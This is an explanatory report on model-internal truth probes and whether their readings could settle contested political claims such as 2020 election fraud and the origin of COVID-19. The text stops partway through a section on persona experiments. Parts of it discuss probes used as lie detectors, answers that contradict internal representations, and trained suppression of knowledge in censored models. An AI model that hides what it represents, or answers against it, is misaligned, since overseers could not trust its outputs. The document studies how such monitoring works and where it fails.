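# Governing the use of model-internal truth probes on politically contested questions

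## What is a truth probe, and how could one enter a political dispute?

A truth probe is a small statistical classifier that estimates whether a language model represents a given statement as true. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The probe uses the numbers the model computes internally while processing the statement, not the model's answer. Researchers have built truth probes since the early 2020s, mainly because a model can output falsehoods about things it has evidently learned.

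Political use of truth probes is so far only an idea. Chatbots answer questions about facts that governments, parties and companies dispute, and examining a model's internals might seem to offer a way to resolve these disputes. Rules for this use would have to set how much weight a probe's output carries as evidence, who decides when it conflicts with a government's stated view, and how the losing side could appeal. Those rules would depend on what a probe does, which is simpler than its name suggests.

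### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then replaces each identifier with a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every list based on the text around it. The list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

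A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. No engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so the same sentence produces different activations after different instructions.

### Building the probe

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to the truthfulness of language models in 2023.

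The builder starts with a label set, which is a collection of statements that someone has marked true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true), and deliberately excluded anything controversial. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, built a more recent label set from 1,149 Wikipedia articles, after a language model had screened out politically or socially controversial subjects. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write four true claims from each article and a minimally altered false version of each claim. In one pair, the true claim is that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, and the false one is that it is a romantic comedy. This produced 9,192 labelled statements, none of them about a current political dispute.

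Next the builder runs every statement through the model and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They looked there because swapping activations in that region between a true statement and a false one changed how likely the model was to output TRUE rather than FALSE.

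Then comes the fitting. Call the recorded list x. A linear probe consists of a direction w, which is a list as long as x, and a single number b, the offset. The output is

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the w and b that give the lowest total penalty over the label set. The penalty is −ln p for a statement labelled true and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled false, so a wrong prediction near 0 or 1 adds far more to the total than one near 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion.

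Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and x = (0.9, 0.4). Then

w·x + b = (2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.4) − 0.5 = 0.9,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71.

That 0.71 is the probe reading, the score a truth probe gives one statement in one context. The statement would add about 0.34 to the total penalty if the builder had labelled it true, and about 1.24 if the builder had labelled it false. The false label would therefore have more influence on how the fitting procedure adjusts w and b.

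A probe's reading depends partly on the mix of true and false statements in its label set, so 0.71 should not be read as a 71 percent chance that the statement is true. Suppose the original label set held equal numbers of true and false statements, and a second builder uses three false statements for every true one. By the standard theory of this kind of fit, w should stay about the same while b falls by ln 3, or roughly 1.1. The same activations now give 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the reading drops from 0.71 to 0.45, below the halfway line, even though the model and the statement have not changed.

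High readings also warrant caution. For x = (3, 1), the original probe's sum is 4.5, which gives a reading of 0.99. A linear probe's reading gets closer to 1 the further the activations lie along w, even if no labelled statement produced activations in that region. A sentence about election fraud may well produce activations in a region where sentences about film genres produced none.

Two competent builders can also get different directions for w from the same data if they use different methods. Marks and Tegmark describe an alternative to searching for w, in which the builder averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference as w. On larger models, this was about as accurate as the fitted version.

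*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single-layer toy model to show one way that training on next-token prediction can produce a true-or-false direction. In the training data, true statements appeared near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a network that kept track of which kind of text it was processing could predict the next tokens better. The network memorised individual facts quickly, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn it the same way, the direction tracks which statements tend to appear together. That is nearly the same as tracking truth for claims about capital cities, but it may not be for claims that whole communities of writers repeat to each other.

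The probes are accurate on statements similar to the labeled examples used to train them. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes correctly classified 94 to 99 percent of unseen, uncontroversial statements, but probes in general often fail on material unlike their training examples.

### Four things that can disagree

People arguing over a chatbot's politics tend to confuse four things, any two of which may differ: the model's answer, the probe reading, the official position (what a government or public body says is true) and what is actually true.

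A probe reading can disagree with the answer given by the same model. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work had found such disagreements, that the probes tended to be more accurate, and that some researchers had concluded that models "lie". The paper examines whether the disagreements could have other causes. The suspicion that a model is lying is sometimes well founded. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, which *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) takes as a sign that training has suppressed knowledge the models still have.

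A probe reading is several steps removed from the facts. After an election, for example, courts, auditors, reporters and partisans write about the vote. Some of that writing enters a model's training data, training shapes the model's activations, and a builder fits a probe to those activations using sentences about something else. Each step can lose or distort information, so a probe reading is primarily evidence about the model. It is evidence about the ballots only to the extent that all these steps preserve the relevant information. A capable model might weigh the published record better than most people do, but it cannot supply a document that nobody has published.

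Other statements cannot be settled by facts at all. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adapted a collection of political statements so that the responses contained only claims nobody can objectively label correct or incorrect. One example is that the right to bear arms is "a fundamental component of personal liberty". A truth probe would still give that sentence a score between 0 and 1, because its sigmoid function returns a number in that range for any statement. Someone therefore has to separate such statements from factual ones before running the probe. Kozlowski and colleagues did this by using separate probes for 360 controversial factual statements and 300 moral ones.

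This sorting leaves contested empirical claims, which evidence could in principle settle but on which political groups disagree. Some claims mix fact and value. Whether "voter fraud is a serious problem", for example, depends on how much fraud there is and how much a country ought to tolerate.

### One settled claim and one unsettled

Contested empirical claims differ in whether the evidence has already settled them, and for a truth probe the difference matters a great deal.

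The claim that massive fraud occurred in the 2020 US presidential election has been settled as false, because people with strong reasons to find fraud looked and did not find it. *After six years, Trump brings his election obsession to primetime* (Riccardi, 2026) recalls that in the weeks after Donald Trump lost, his own appointees at the Justice Department, the cybersecurity agencies and the intelligence departments all called the election fair and free of major fraud. Arizona lawmakers pursued an audit of Maricopa County, which also found no evidence of fraud, as the outlet News From The States reported in *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). *Ahead of Trump speech, we revisit 2020 election fraud claims* (Min and Sherman, 2026) reports that national intelligence experts found foreign attempts to sway the election, but no tampering with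 the votes or the count.

A settled question can still be disputed, as the 2020 US presidential election shows. President Trump returned to election security in a prime-time address on July 16, 2026, and Gore, Farley and colleagues (2026), in *FactChecking Trump's Election Security Speech*, found that he offered no evidence of widespread fraud. Riccardi describes a second-term effort to use government power to rewrite "well-settled history", with nominees for high office declining to say directly who won in 2020. The people who spoke for the US government in late 2020 and those who speak for it in 2026 therefore contradict each other, with no new evidence to explain the change. Anyone who graded chatbots against the official position would have had to change the answer key between those dates.

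No public evidence has settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or, as the main rival account holds, passed to people from an infected animal. Governments have taken positions anyway. A documented infection among laboratory staff would do much to settle the question, as would an infected animal from before the first human cases.

A truth probe cannot indicate that a claim is unsettled, because its label set contained only statements marked true or false. A reading near 0.5 could mean that the model represents the evidence as balanced, or that the sentence produced activations unlike those from the labeled statements. A reading of 0.9 would be worse, because it would appear to settle the question.

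The wording of both claims matters because a probe reading applies only to the sentence tested. "Massive" fraud has no agreed threshold and might mean enough to change the result or just more than usual. An official and an auditor could each quote an accurate reading for a slightly different sentence and seem to contradict each other.

### A hypothetical complaint

Suppose a government health department runs a chatbot. When people ask where COVID-19 came from, the chatbot says it came from a laboratory, which is also the department's official position. An outside auditor gets access to the model, runs a truth probe on the sentence "COVID-19 came from a laboratory" and publishes a reading of 0.15. Newspapers report that the government's own AI does not believe the government, and the minister objects.

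She has several grounds for challenging the reading. The auditor's label set covered film genres and Spanish vocabulary. A slightly different sentence might have scored 0.4. And a language model's activations are not virological evidence, however the auditor measures them. She could be right on every point even if the virus came from an animal. No adjudicator (the person or body with authority to rule on the conflict) could check the reading against the facts, because nobody knows where the virus came from.

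In another case, an election office runs the chatbot, which answers that massive fraud occurred in 2020. The official in charge holds the same view, and the auditor publishes a probe reading of 0.08. The official can raise the same objections to the probe, and they are just as good. But the adjudicator does not need the probe, because the audits and the statements of Trump's own appointees decide the factual question. Even a reading of 0.95 would not have changed the answer.

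A probe's reading is redundant as evidence about the world when a claim is settled, and nobody can verify the reading when the claim is unsettled. In either version of the complaint, the probe might still help show whether the chatbot outputs one thing while representing another, and so whether somebody trained or instructed it to follow a political line. That question is narrower than who is right about the virus or the election, but it is politically explosive. The evidence also needs careful interpretation, since Kozlowski and colleagues found that an instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative can change the readings on controversial statements.

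### Who might use a reading, and who does

The auditor in this story needed access to the model's activations, which limits who can do such an audit. Outsiders can run a probe on a model whose developer has released its weights, the learned numbers that define it. For a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation.

The most modest use would be an internal audit, in which the developer checks its own model before release and keeps the readings private. A public agency could go further and make probe readings part of its procurement test, refusing to buy a chatbot whose answers and readings diverge too often. A regulator might accept readings as one piece of evidence among others in a case about misleading output. ARI, a US policy group, recommends using interpretability methods (techniques for studying a model's internals) in roughly this way, as "useful (but not comprehensive) evidence"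 about AI systems. The most ambitious use would be a public label that shows a score beside each answer. It is also the use most likely to mislead, because a reader who sees "0.71" next to a claim about an election will take it for the probability that the claim is true.

All four are proposals. As of December 2026, no institution is known to use truth probes to settle a political dispute.

Some organisations run probes for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses them in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes use the same formula but add a threshold, and a score above it can trigger a safeguard. In one version, the probe classifies only the clear cases and a full language model handles the uncertain ones. Labels are easier to obtain for this purpose because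 the developer can decide which requests count as attacks, whereas in a political dispute people disagree about the labels themselves. Anthropic experimented with interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. This was a kind of internal audit, though not of political facts.

Other organisations monitor what chatbots output on politics and current events without examining the models' internals. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested the answers of widely used models. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reported that the models were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on false claims circulating online and counted 39 major errors in five months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has called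 for systems that "probe" models on a wide range of topics daily or weekly, by which it means asking them questions.

The closest a government has come to bringing a truth probe into a political dispute is testing whether such tools work. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models instructed to lie, and then on 13 models whose hidden beliefs the team had verified separately. The detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities performed much worse on the second group. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving conclude that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

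## What does a probe reading measure?

The UK researchers asked whether lie detectors can support claims about "model beliefs". Their question assumes that a probe reading measures a belief, but the reading might measure something else. A reading has three main interpretations, and each would give an adjudicator a different reason to care about it.

Under the truth interpretation, a capable model works out which statements are true because this helps it predict text, and the probe recovers the result. A reading would then be evidence about the contested question itself. Under the belief interpretation, the reading shows what the model treats as true when it produces answers, even if the model is wrong. That could help an auditor check whether a chatbot's answers differ from what it internally treats as true. Under the text interpretation, the reading shows which statements the training text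 presents as true, so it is evidence about what people have written.

For most sentences, the three interpretations predict the same probe reading. For example, Paris is in France, nearly every text puts it there, and a well-trained model represents it as being there. Testing which interpretation is right requires sentences or models for which they predict different readings, and few experiments have used any.

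### The early case for truth

Marks and Tegmark provided the best early evidence for the truth interpretation. They fitted probes to one kind of statement and tested them on others, because a probe that had only picked up a quirk of its label set should fail on a different kind. Number comparisons and statements about Spanish vocabulary, for example, have little in common except that each can be true or false. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified more than 95 percent of the vocabulary statements correctly.

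The probes might still have been detecting likely text, since true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. Negation reverses that relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text with no factual content, and these did worse than chance on some of the factual statements. The truth probes were therefore using something other than probability.

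The third piece of evidence comes from an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark changed the 13-billion-parameter model's activations. They had the model label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE, and added a probe's direction w to the activations of the false ones. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones). Using statements about cities and their negations, they computed one direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and it scored 0.85. A direction fitted to the same statements scored only 0.33, although the two classified the translations about equally well. So a probe can be accurate while its direction has relatively little influence on the model's answers.

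The difference-of-averages direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though the text contained no facts. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish translations, but Marks and Tegmark listed the result as an open question. Moving activations along w does change the model's answers, but it is less clear that this changes a representation of truth.

They also acknowledged that, because they had left out controversial statements, their results cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". This limit matters a great deal for politics, because a contested claim can have one of these properties without the others.

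### Negation and other substitutes for truth

In an early criticism, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained only on the other topics classified 81 to 83 percent of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

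A score below chance means that the errors followed a pattern. The probes apparently tended to give high readings to sentences linking the earth, the sun and an orbit, with or without the word "doesn't". Marks and Tegmark suggest that mid-sized models may represent something like "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". This would be a serious fault in a political dispute, where one side usually asserts what the other denies. "Massive fraud occurred in 2020" and "Massive fraud did not occur in 2020" share nearly all their words, so a probe that tracked association might give both similar readings.

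Builders can largely fix this fault by training probes on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark got better results on such sentences by including both statements and their negations in the label set. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted new probes directly to negated sentences, and the non-linear version lost almost no accuracy. They conclude that the fault lay in the trained probes, not in the model's representations.

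Levinstein and Herrmann have a second objection that is harder to fix. A probe learns to predict the label, and many properties other than truth would predict the labels equally well. They list several, including being true and easy to verify online, being true and socially acceptable to assert, being accepted by the scientific community, and being "true or believed by most Westerners". A probe that had found any of these would have scored well on the original test sentences. A builder can rule out some of these properties with a better label set, but ruling out all of them would take sentences that nobody can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann give a political example, the claim that a $15 minimum wage will increase unemployment.

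### The same claim in other words

Haller and colleagues also found a weakness that refitting the probe does not remove. They took statements whose truth was known and changed only their surface form by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranging the clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating the statements into French or Spanish. They then fitted new probes to the altered statements, so a poor score would reflect the model's activations and not a probe's unfamiliarity with the format. They analysed more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

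The study scored probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scores for the simplest statements started at 0.96 or above. Scores fell on every dataset as the wording grew less like the text the model usually predicts, and they fell fastest on the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark had found that probes carried over better between topics in larger models. Both findings may hold, since a change of topic is different from a change of wording.

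The effect of rewording also varied by subject. The probes held up well on sociology, but on school-level US and world history they started out accurate and then deteriorated sharply. History is closer to what governments and parties argue about. Translation hurt the probes more than its effect on the text's predictability would suggest, so a French ministry and a British one might get different readings for the same claim.

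Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of these alterations are artificial, and they did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are hard to generate reliably. The result is still a problem for the truth interpretation, because a fact does not depend on word order. It is almost as much of a problem for the belief interpretation, because someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun will normally accept the same claim with a typing error in it.

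### From a reading to a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true could help a system predict text, and that whether a given model does so is an empirical question. But they doubt that we can infer a belief from a probe reading.

Their analogy is a forecaster who depends entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is reliably wrong, so the forecaster does well by predicting the opposite. The information in the forecasts comes only from the uncle, but the forecasts are not his opinion, and he still buys the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate predictions from activations that the model uses in some other way, or not at all.

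To rule this out, they borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. High accuracy on a test set shows only that the pattern carries information. Interventions like Marks and Tegmark's give evidence about whether the model uses it, but researchers would have to repeat them on political sentences before concluding that a model uses the same direction there.

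Liu and colleagues looked for reasons, other than a hidden belief, that a model's answer might disagree with its probe. They put questions with known answers to two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the probability each model gave to its answer with the probability from a linear probe. They call it confabulation when the model is confident in its answer but the probe is uncertain, and heterogeneity when the model's answers are better on some questions and the probe's are better on others. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and they add that even this does not show an intention to deceive.

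Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets. The third, a collection of true and false assertions written by crowdworkers, had a significant number of them, along with many cases where the probe itself was wrong. It also had the widest gap in accuracy: GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 percent of the time and the probe 71.0 percent. On science exam questions, the figures were 84.1 and 88.6 percent, and combining the two in a weighted average raised accuracy to 90.5 percent. An average can only beat both methods if each contains information that the other lacks. The two methods therefore appear to draw on partly different processes inside the model, which could explain their disagreements without assuming that the model is lying.

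Some of the probe's advantage also came from its training on thousands of labelled examples, which the model did not have. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on labelled questions as well, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and by 4.0 on the crowdworkers' assertions.

Both models are old and tiny by current standards, and neither is a chatbot trained to avoid particular subjects. The proportions may be quite different today, and the Qwen models' answers about Tiananmen suggest that deliberate suppression is now a real possibility. But the categories are still useful. Before a newspaper reports that a government's AI does not believe the government's claims, someone should check whether the answer and the probe reading are both confident, and whether the probe's confidence is meaningful for that kind of sentence.

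### How training text produces a truth direction

The text interpretation has a mechanism behind it: the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which true statements appear near other true ones. Their model also puts a number on what a network gains by telling true text from false. Each training sequence contains a subject and its answer, followed by another subject and its answer. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, a network that infers from the first answer which kind of sequence it is processing saves

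H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

on its prediction of the second answer. For ρ = 0.8 the saving is about 0.72 bits, and the maximum is 1 bit, at ρ = 0.5. The "correct" answer in this toy world is simply the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. Nothing outside the text enters the calculation. If most of the text repeated a falsehood, and repeated it next to accepted facts, the same mechanism would group the falsehood with the truths.

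The evidence from real text is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is a loose measure of lying or error, since an accurate report that a minister did not resign would probably count as a false event. In a more direct test, Llama 3 8B assigned the correct ending of a sentence less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

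The cleanest test of the three interpretations comes from *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), though the experiment was designed to test whether a model's behaviour changes with what it has read about the people who use AI. Kumar and colleagues generated four sets of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, from the same 1,625 scenarios. The sets differed in the main motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or just getting a task done. They then trained a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each set of more than 12,000 documents.

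The researchers fitted one truth probe to the original model, using statements about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. They then applied it unchanged to all four copies to see what each had absorbed. In each copy, the activations for claims from its own documents lay further in the "true" direction than those for claims from the other three copies' documents. The pattern held when the researchers negated the claims.

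The probe and the facts about AI users were the same for every copy. Only the training text differed, and the readings followed it. At most one of the four incompatible accounts of users' main motive can be right, so in at least three copies the highest reading was for a false account. This is strong evidence that the readings don't measure truth for claims where the training text leans one way. It also suggests that anyone who supplies enough of that text can change the reading.

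The experiment also gives the belief interpretation some support, because the copies behaved as though the accounts were true. The copy trained on stories of exploitation saw bad intentions in 78 percent of benign requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. In a game where a player can send up to $10 in the hope of a return, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training changed both the readings and the behaviour, but that does not establish that the models used the probe's direction when deciding what to send.

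The belief and text interpretations are largely compatible, since a language model's beliefs, if it has any, must come largely from what it has read. The harder question is whether a model only tracks how often a claim is repeated or also how reliable its sources are. One dataset used by Haller and colleagues, TruthfulQA, consists of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Probes fitted to it still separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, so models represent more than how popular a claim is. But reference works and journalists have debunked most famous misconceptions many times, and that debunking is in the training text too. The evidence best fits a modified text interpretation, in which a reading mainly reflects what is presented as true in the kinds of text the model has learned to recognise as usually right. Such text may be an excellent guide to chemistry,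 but it is divided on questions that divide experts or governments.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

All three interpretations assume that a statement falls somewhere on a scale from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. It treats a statement as true for a model if the model's stored knowledge supports it above some threshold, and as false if that knowledge supports its negation above the threshold. A statement that meets neither condition belongs to a third class, "neither".

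Researchers needed examples that no model could have learned, so they used a program to build new names from the letter patterns of real ones. This produced sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". An ordinary probe that separates true from false can fail badly on such sentences. For example, a difference-of-averages probe gave a high score to "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", although neither place exists.

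One alternative is to train three probes, which separately detect true, false and neither, and convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a sentence scores 1 for true, 0 for false and 2 for neither. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Without the score for neither, the same calculation would give 0.73 for true, so a reader would see a fairly confident "true" for a sentence that the three-way probe rates as most likely neither.

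The method also gives no classification when a score falls outside the reliable range, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad determine using labelled statements set aside for this purpose. Across 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for true and false, and that truth and falsehood were not always opposites.

An adjudicator might want to use the third class for claims about the origin of COVID-19. The definition covers them in principle, because a model whose knowledge weakly supports both accounts should put the claim in that class, but the training examples do not. Nobody has written about Staakess, an invented place, while millions of pages discuss the laboratory theory. A probe that has learned to recognise unfamiliar names may not respond to a familiar dispute, and reliability limits set on statements about cities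 and medicines may not hold for virology. The claim about the virus is also either true or false, and the public does not know which, unlike a claim about a place that does not exist.

### The label problem

Every supervised truth probe is trained on statements labeled true or false, and what it measures depends on those labels. There is no good way to choose the labeled statements when the probe will be used on contested claims. Uncontroversial statements are easy to label, but a probe trained on them has to extrapolate to contested ones. Training on contested statements reduces that extrapolation, but someone must first decide which of them are true.

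A probe can classify every statement in its label set correctly and still fail when extrapolated to other statements. Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is +1 for a statement that people commonly assert and −1 for one that they do not. In a label set of uncontroversial statements, the two entries always match. With an offset of zero, the directions (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then all give a reading of 0.88 for every true statement and 0.12 for every false one. All three have the same total penalty, so the labels give no basis for choosing among them.

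Now take a statement that is false but commonly asserted, with activations of (−1, +1):

| Direction w | What it responds to | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | truth | 0.12 |
| (0, 2) | common assertion | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | both equally | 0.50 |

More labelled statements of the same kind would not break the tie. Fitting software is usually set up to favour small weights, so it would select (1, 1). The resulting 0.50 looks like a finding that the evidence is balanced, but the statement is false. Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, which have thousands of noisy entries, but the label set still provides no way to distinguish between properties that always coincide in it.

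Adding contested statements to a probe's training set would teach it to predict whatever the labels record. Kozlowski and colleagues have a collection of opposing pairs of such statements on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity. They had GPT-5-mini predict which statement in each pair liberals would endorse and which conservatives would, and they describe these predictions as hypotheses about partisan endorsement, "not ground truth". They used the collection only for testing. A probe trained on these labels would detect partisan endorsement. If a government agency labeled the statements true or false instead, the probe would learn to reproduce the agency's verdicts, so a later reading that agreed with the agency would not be independent support for its position.

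How the labeller treats doubtful material can also change a probe's readings of statements that nobody doubts. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) fitted Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then refitted it on the same models' unchanged activations after moving one doubtful group into the "true" class. When the invented-name sentences counted as true, the probe's classification changed for 4.8 percent of statements about cities, 12.2 percent of those about medicines and 40.6 percent of those about word definitions. Most of the changes among the definitions were from true to not true.

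Moving sentences about well-known fictional worlds, such as Gotham City, into the "true" class changed far fewer verdicts, at most 8.2 percent in any subject. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since models are trained on text about Batman and can distinguish it from geographical facts. The study leaves disputed claims to future work, so it is unknown whether political claims would behave like sentences about Gotham or like those about Staakess. The results do mean that a labeller could alter a probe's verdicts without changing the model or mislabelling any ordinary facts.

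Another option is to train a probe without labels. Contrast-consistent search does this by taking statements paired with their negations and looking for a probe whose two readings for each pair add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple factual sentences and got between 50 and 57 percent accuracy. At the model's last layer, the probe's average reading was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They also point out that this kind of consistency cannot single out truth, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1.

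A better test would use claims that were disputed when a model's training data ended and that evidence has since settled. If probe readings matched the eventual answer more often than a simple count of published opinion at the time, that would be some reason to trust a reading on a current dispute. None of the experiments above attempted this test. It would need many such claims, chosen by someone both sides trusted to judge what had been settled.

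### What a high reading permits one to say

Suppose a probe trained on uncontroversial facts returns 0.9 for "Massive fraud occurred in the 2020 US presidential election". An auditor can report that, in this model and for this wording, the sentence's activations are more like those of the true statements in the probe's training set than those of the false ones. Because the evidence shows the claim is false, the auditor can add that something has gone wrong. The probe may be responding to associated words, the model's training text may have contained a lot of writing that presents the fraud as real, or someone may have trained or instructed the model to treat the claim as true.

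To narrow this down, the auditor could test the denial as well as the assertion, try other wordings and a translation, refit the probe with a different label set, and remove any instructions about how the model should answer. If the reading stays high throughout, the auditor can fairly conclude that the model represents a false claim much as it represents accepted facts. That is a defect a developer or buyer would want to know about, but it is not a reason to reopen the audits.

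From a reading of 0.9 for "COVID-19 came from a laboratory", an auditor can make the same minimal report about activations, and the same follow-up tests would make it firmer. If the report survived them, the auditor could reasonably suspect that the model's original training text, or some later training, favours the laboratory account. But the auditor could not call the reading right or wrong, and a model trained on a different mix of text might produce a reading of 0.2. The auditor also could not say that the evidence favours a laboratory origin, because nobody has shown that readings on open questions track the strength of the evidence rather than the volume or style of the writing about it.

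## What have probes shown on political questions?

Very few experiments have run truth probes on contested political claims. In the most direct one, Kozlowski and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction could move a probe's typical reading on a set of disputed claims from clearly true to clearly false. The same instruction barely affected readings on ordinary facts.

### One probe, two personas

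The instruction was a persona prompt, a request that the model answer as a certain kind of person. Kozlowski and colleagues used "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared the results with those from no prompt. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers trained three kinds of truth probe on the uncontroversial Wikipedia statements, always without a persona. The first was an ordinary linear probe. The second used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into components meant to be easier to interpret. The third used the activations for hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "verified" versus "incorrect" and "mistaken". Picking the words by hand was meant to make the probe depend less on accidental features of the label set.

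They then applied the probes, unchanged, to their 360 controversial statements on 12 topics. They expected liberals to endorse half of the statements and conservatives to endorse the other half. The probes used the activations at the last token before the model began its answer.

The probes were 94 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary facts, and their accuracy held up under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona.

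The results for controversial claims were very different. For claims that liberals were expected to endorse, the linear probe's median reading rose from 0.86 without a persona to 0.98 with the liberal persona, and the sparse-autoencoder probe's median rose from 0.68 to 0.75. With the conservative persona, the medians of all three probes fell well below 0.5.

The liberal persona raised the probe's reading from 0.86 to 0.98, which looks small because the sigmoid compresses high values. The underlying sum, w·x + b, roughly doubled, from about 1.8 to about 3.9. The conservative persona made the sum negative. The probe's w and b were the same throughout, so both changes came entirely from the model's activations.

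For claims that conservatives were expected to endorse, all three probes gave much higher readings under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. Many of these claims still scored as false under the conservative persona, which matches the model's answers. For example, the model rarely denied that climate change is real, even when told to answer as a conservative.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the linear and hand-picked-word probes. They tested whether chance could explain the results by swapping the persona labels for whole topics, in all 4,096 possible combinations, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for 140 comparisons. Only one significant difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected, for the linear probe on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. The pattern is therefore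 not limited to one model, although 12 topics is a small sample of politics.

There are two plausible explanations for the shift. One is that a persona makes the model represent claims roughly as that side's writing presents them. To support this, the researchers trained simple word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens for each side. Differences in how the language models related concepts under the two personas correlated with differences between the two bodies of text, at an average of 0.64 across the eight models.

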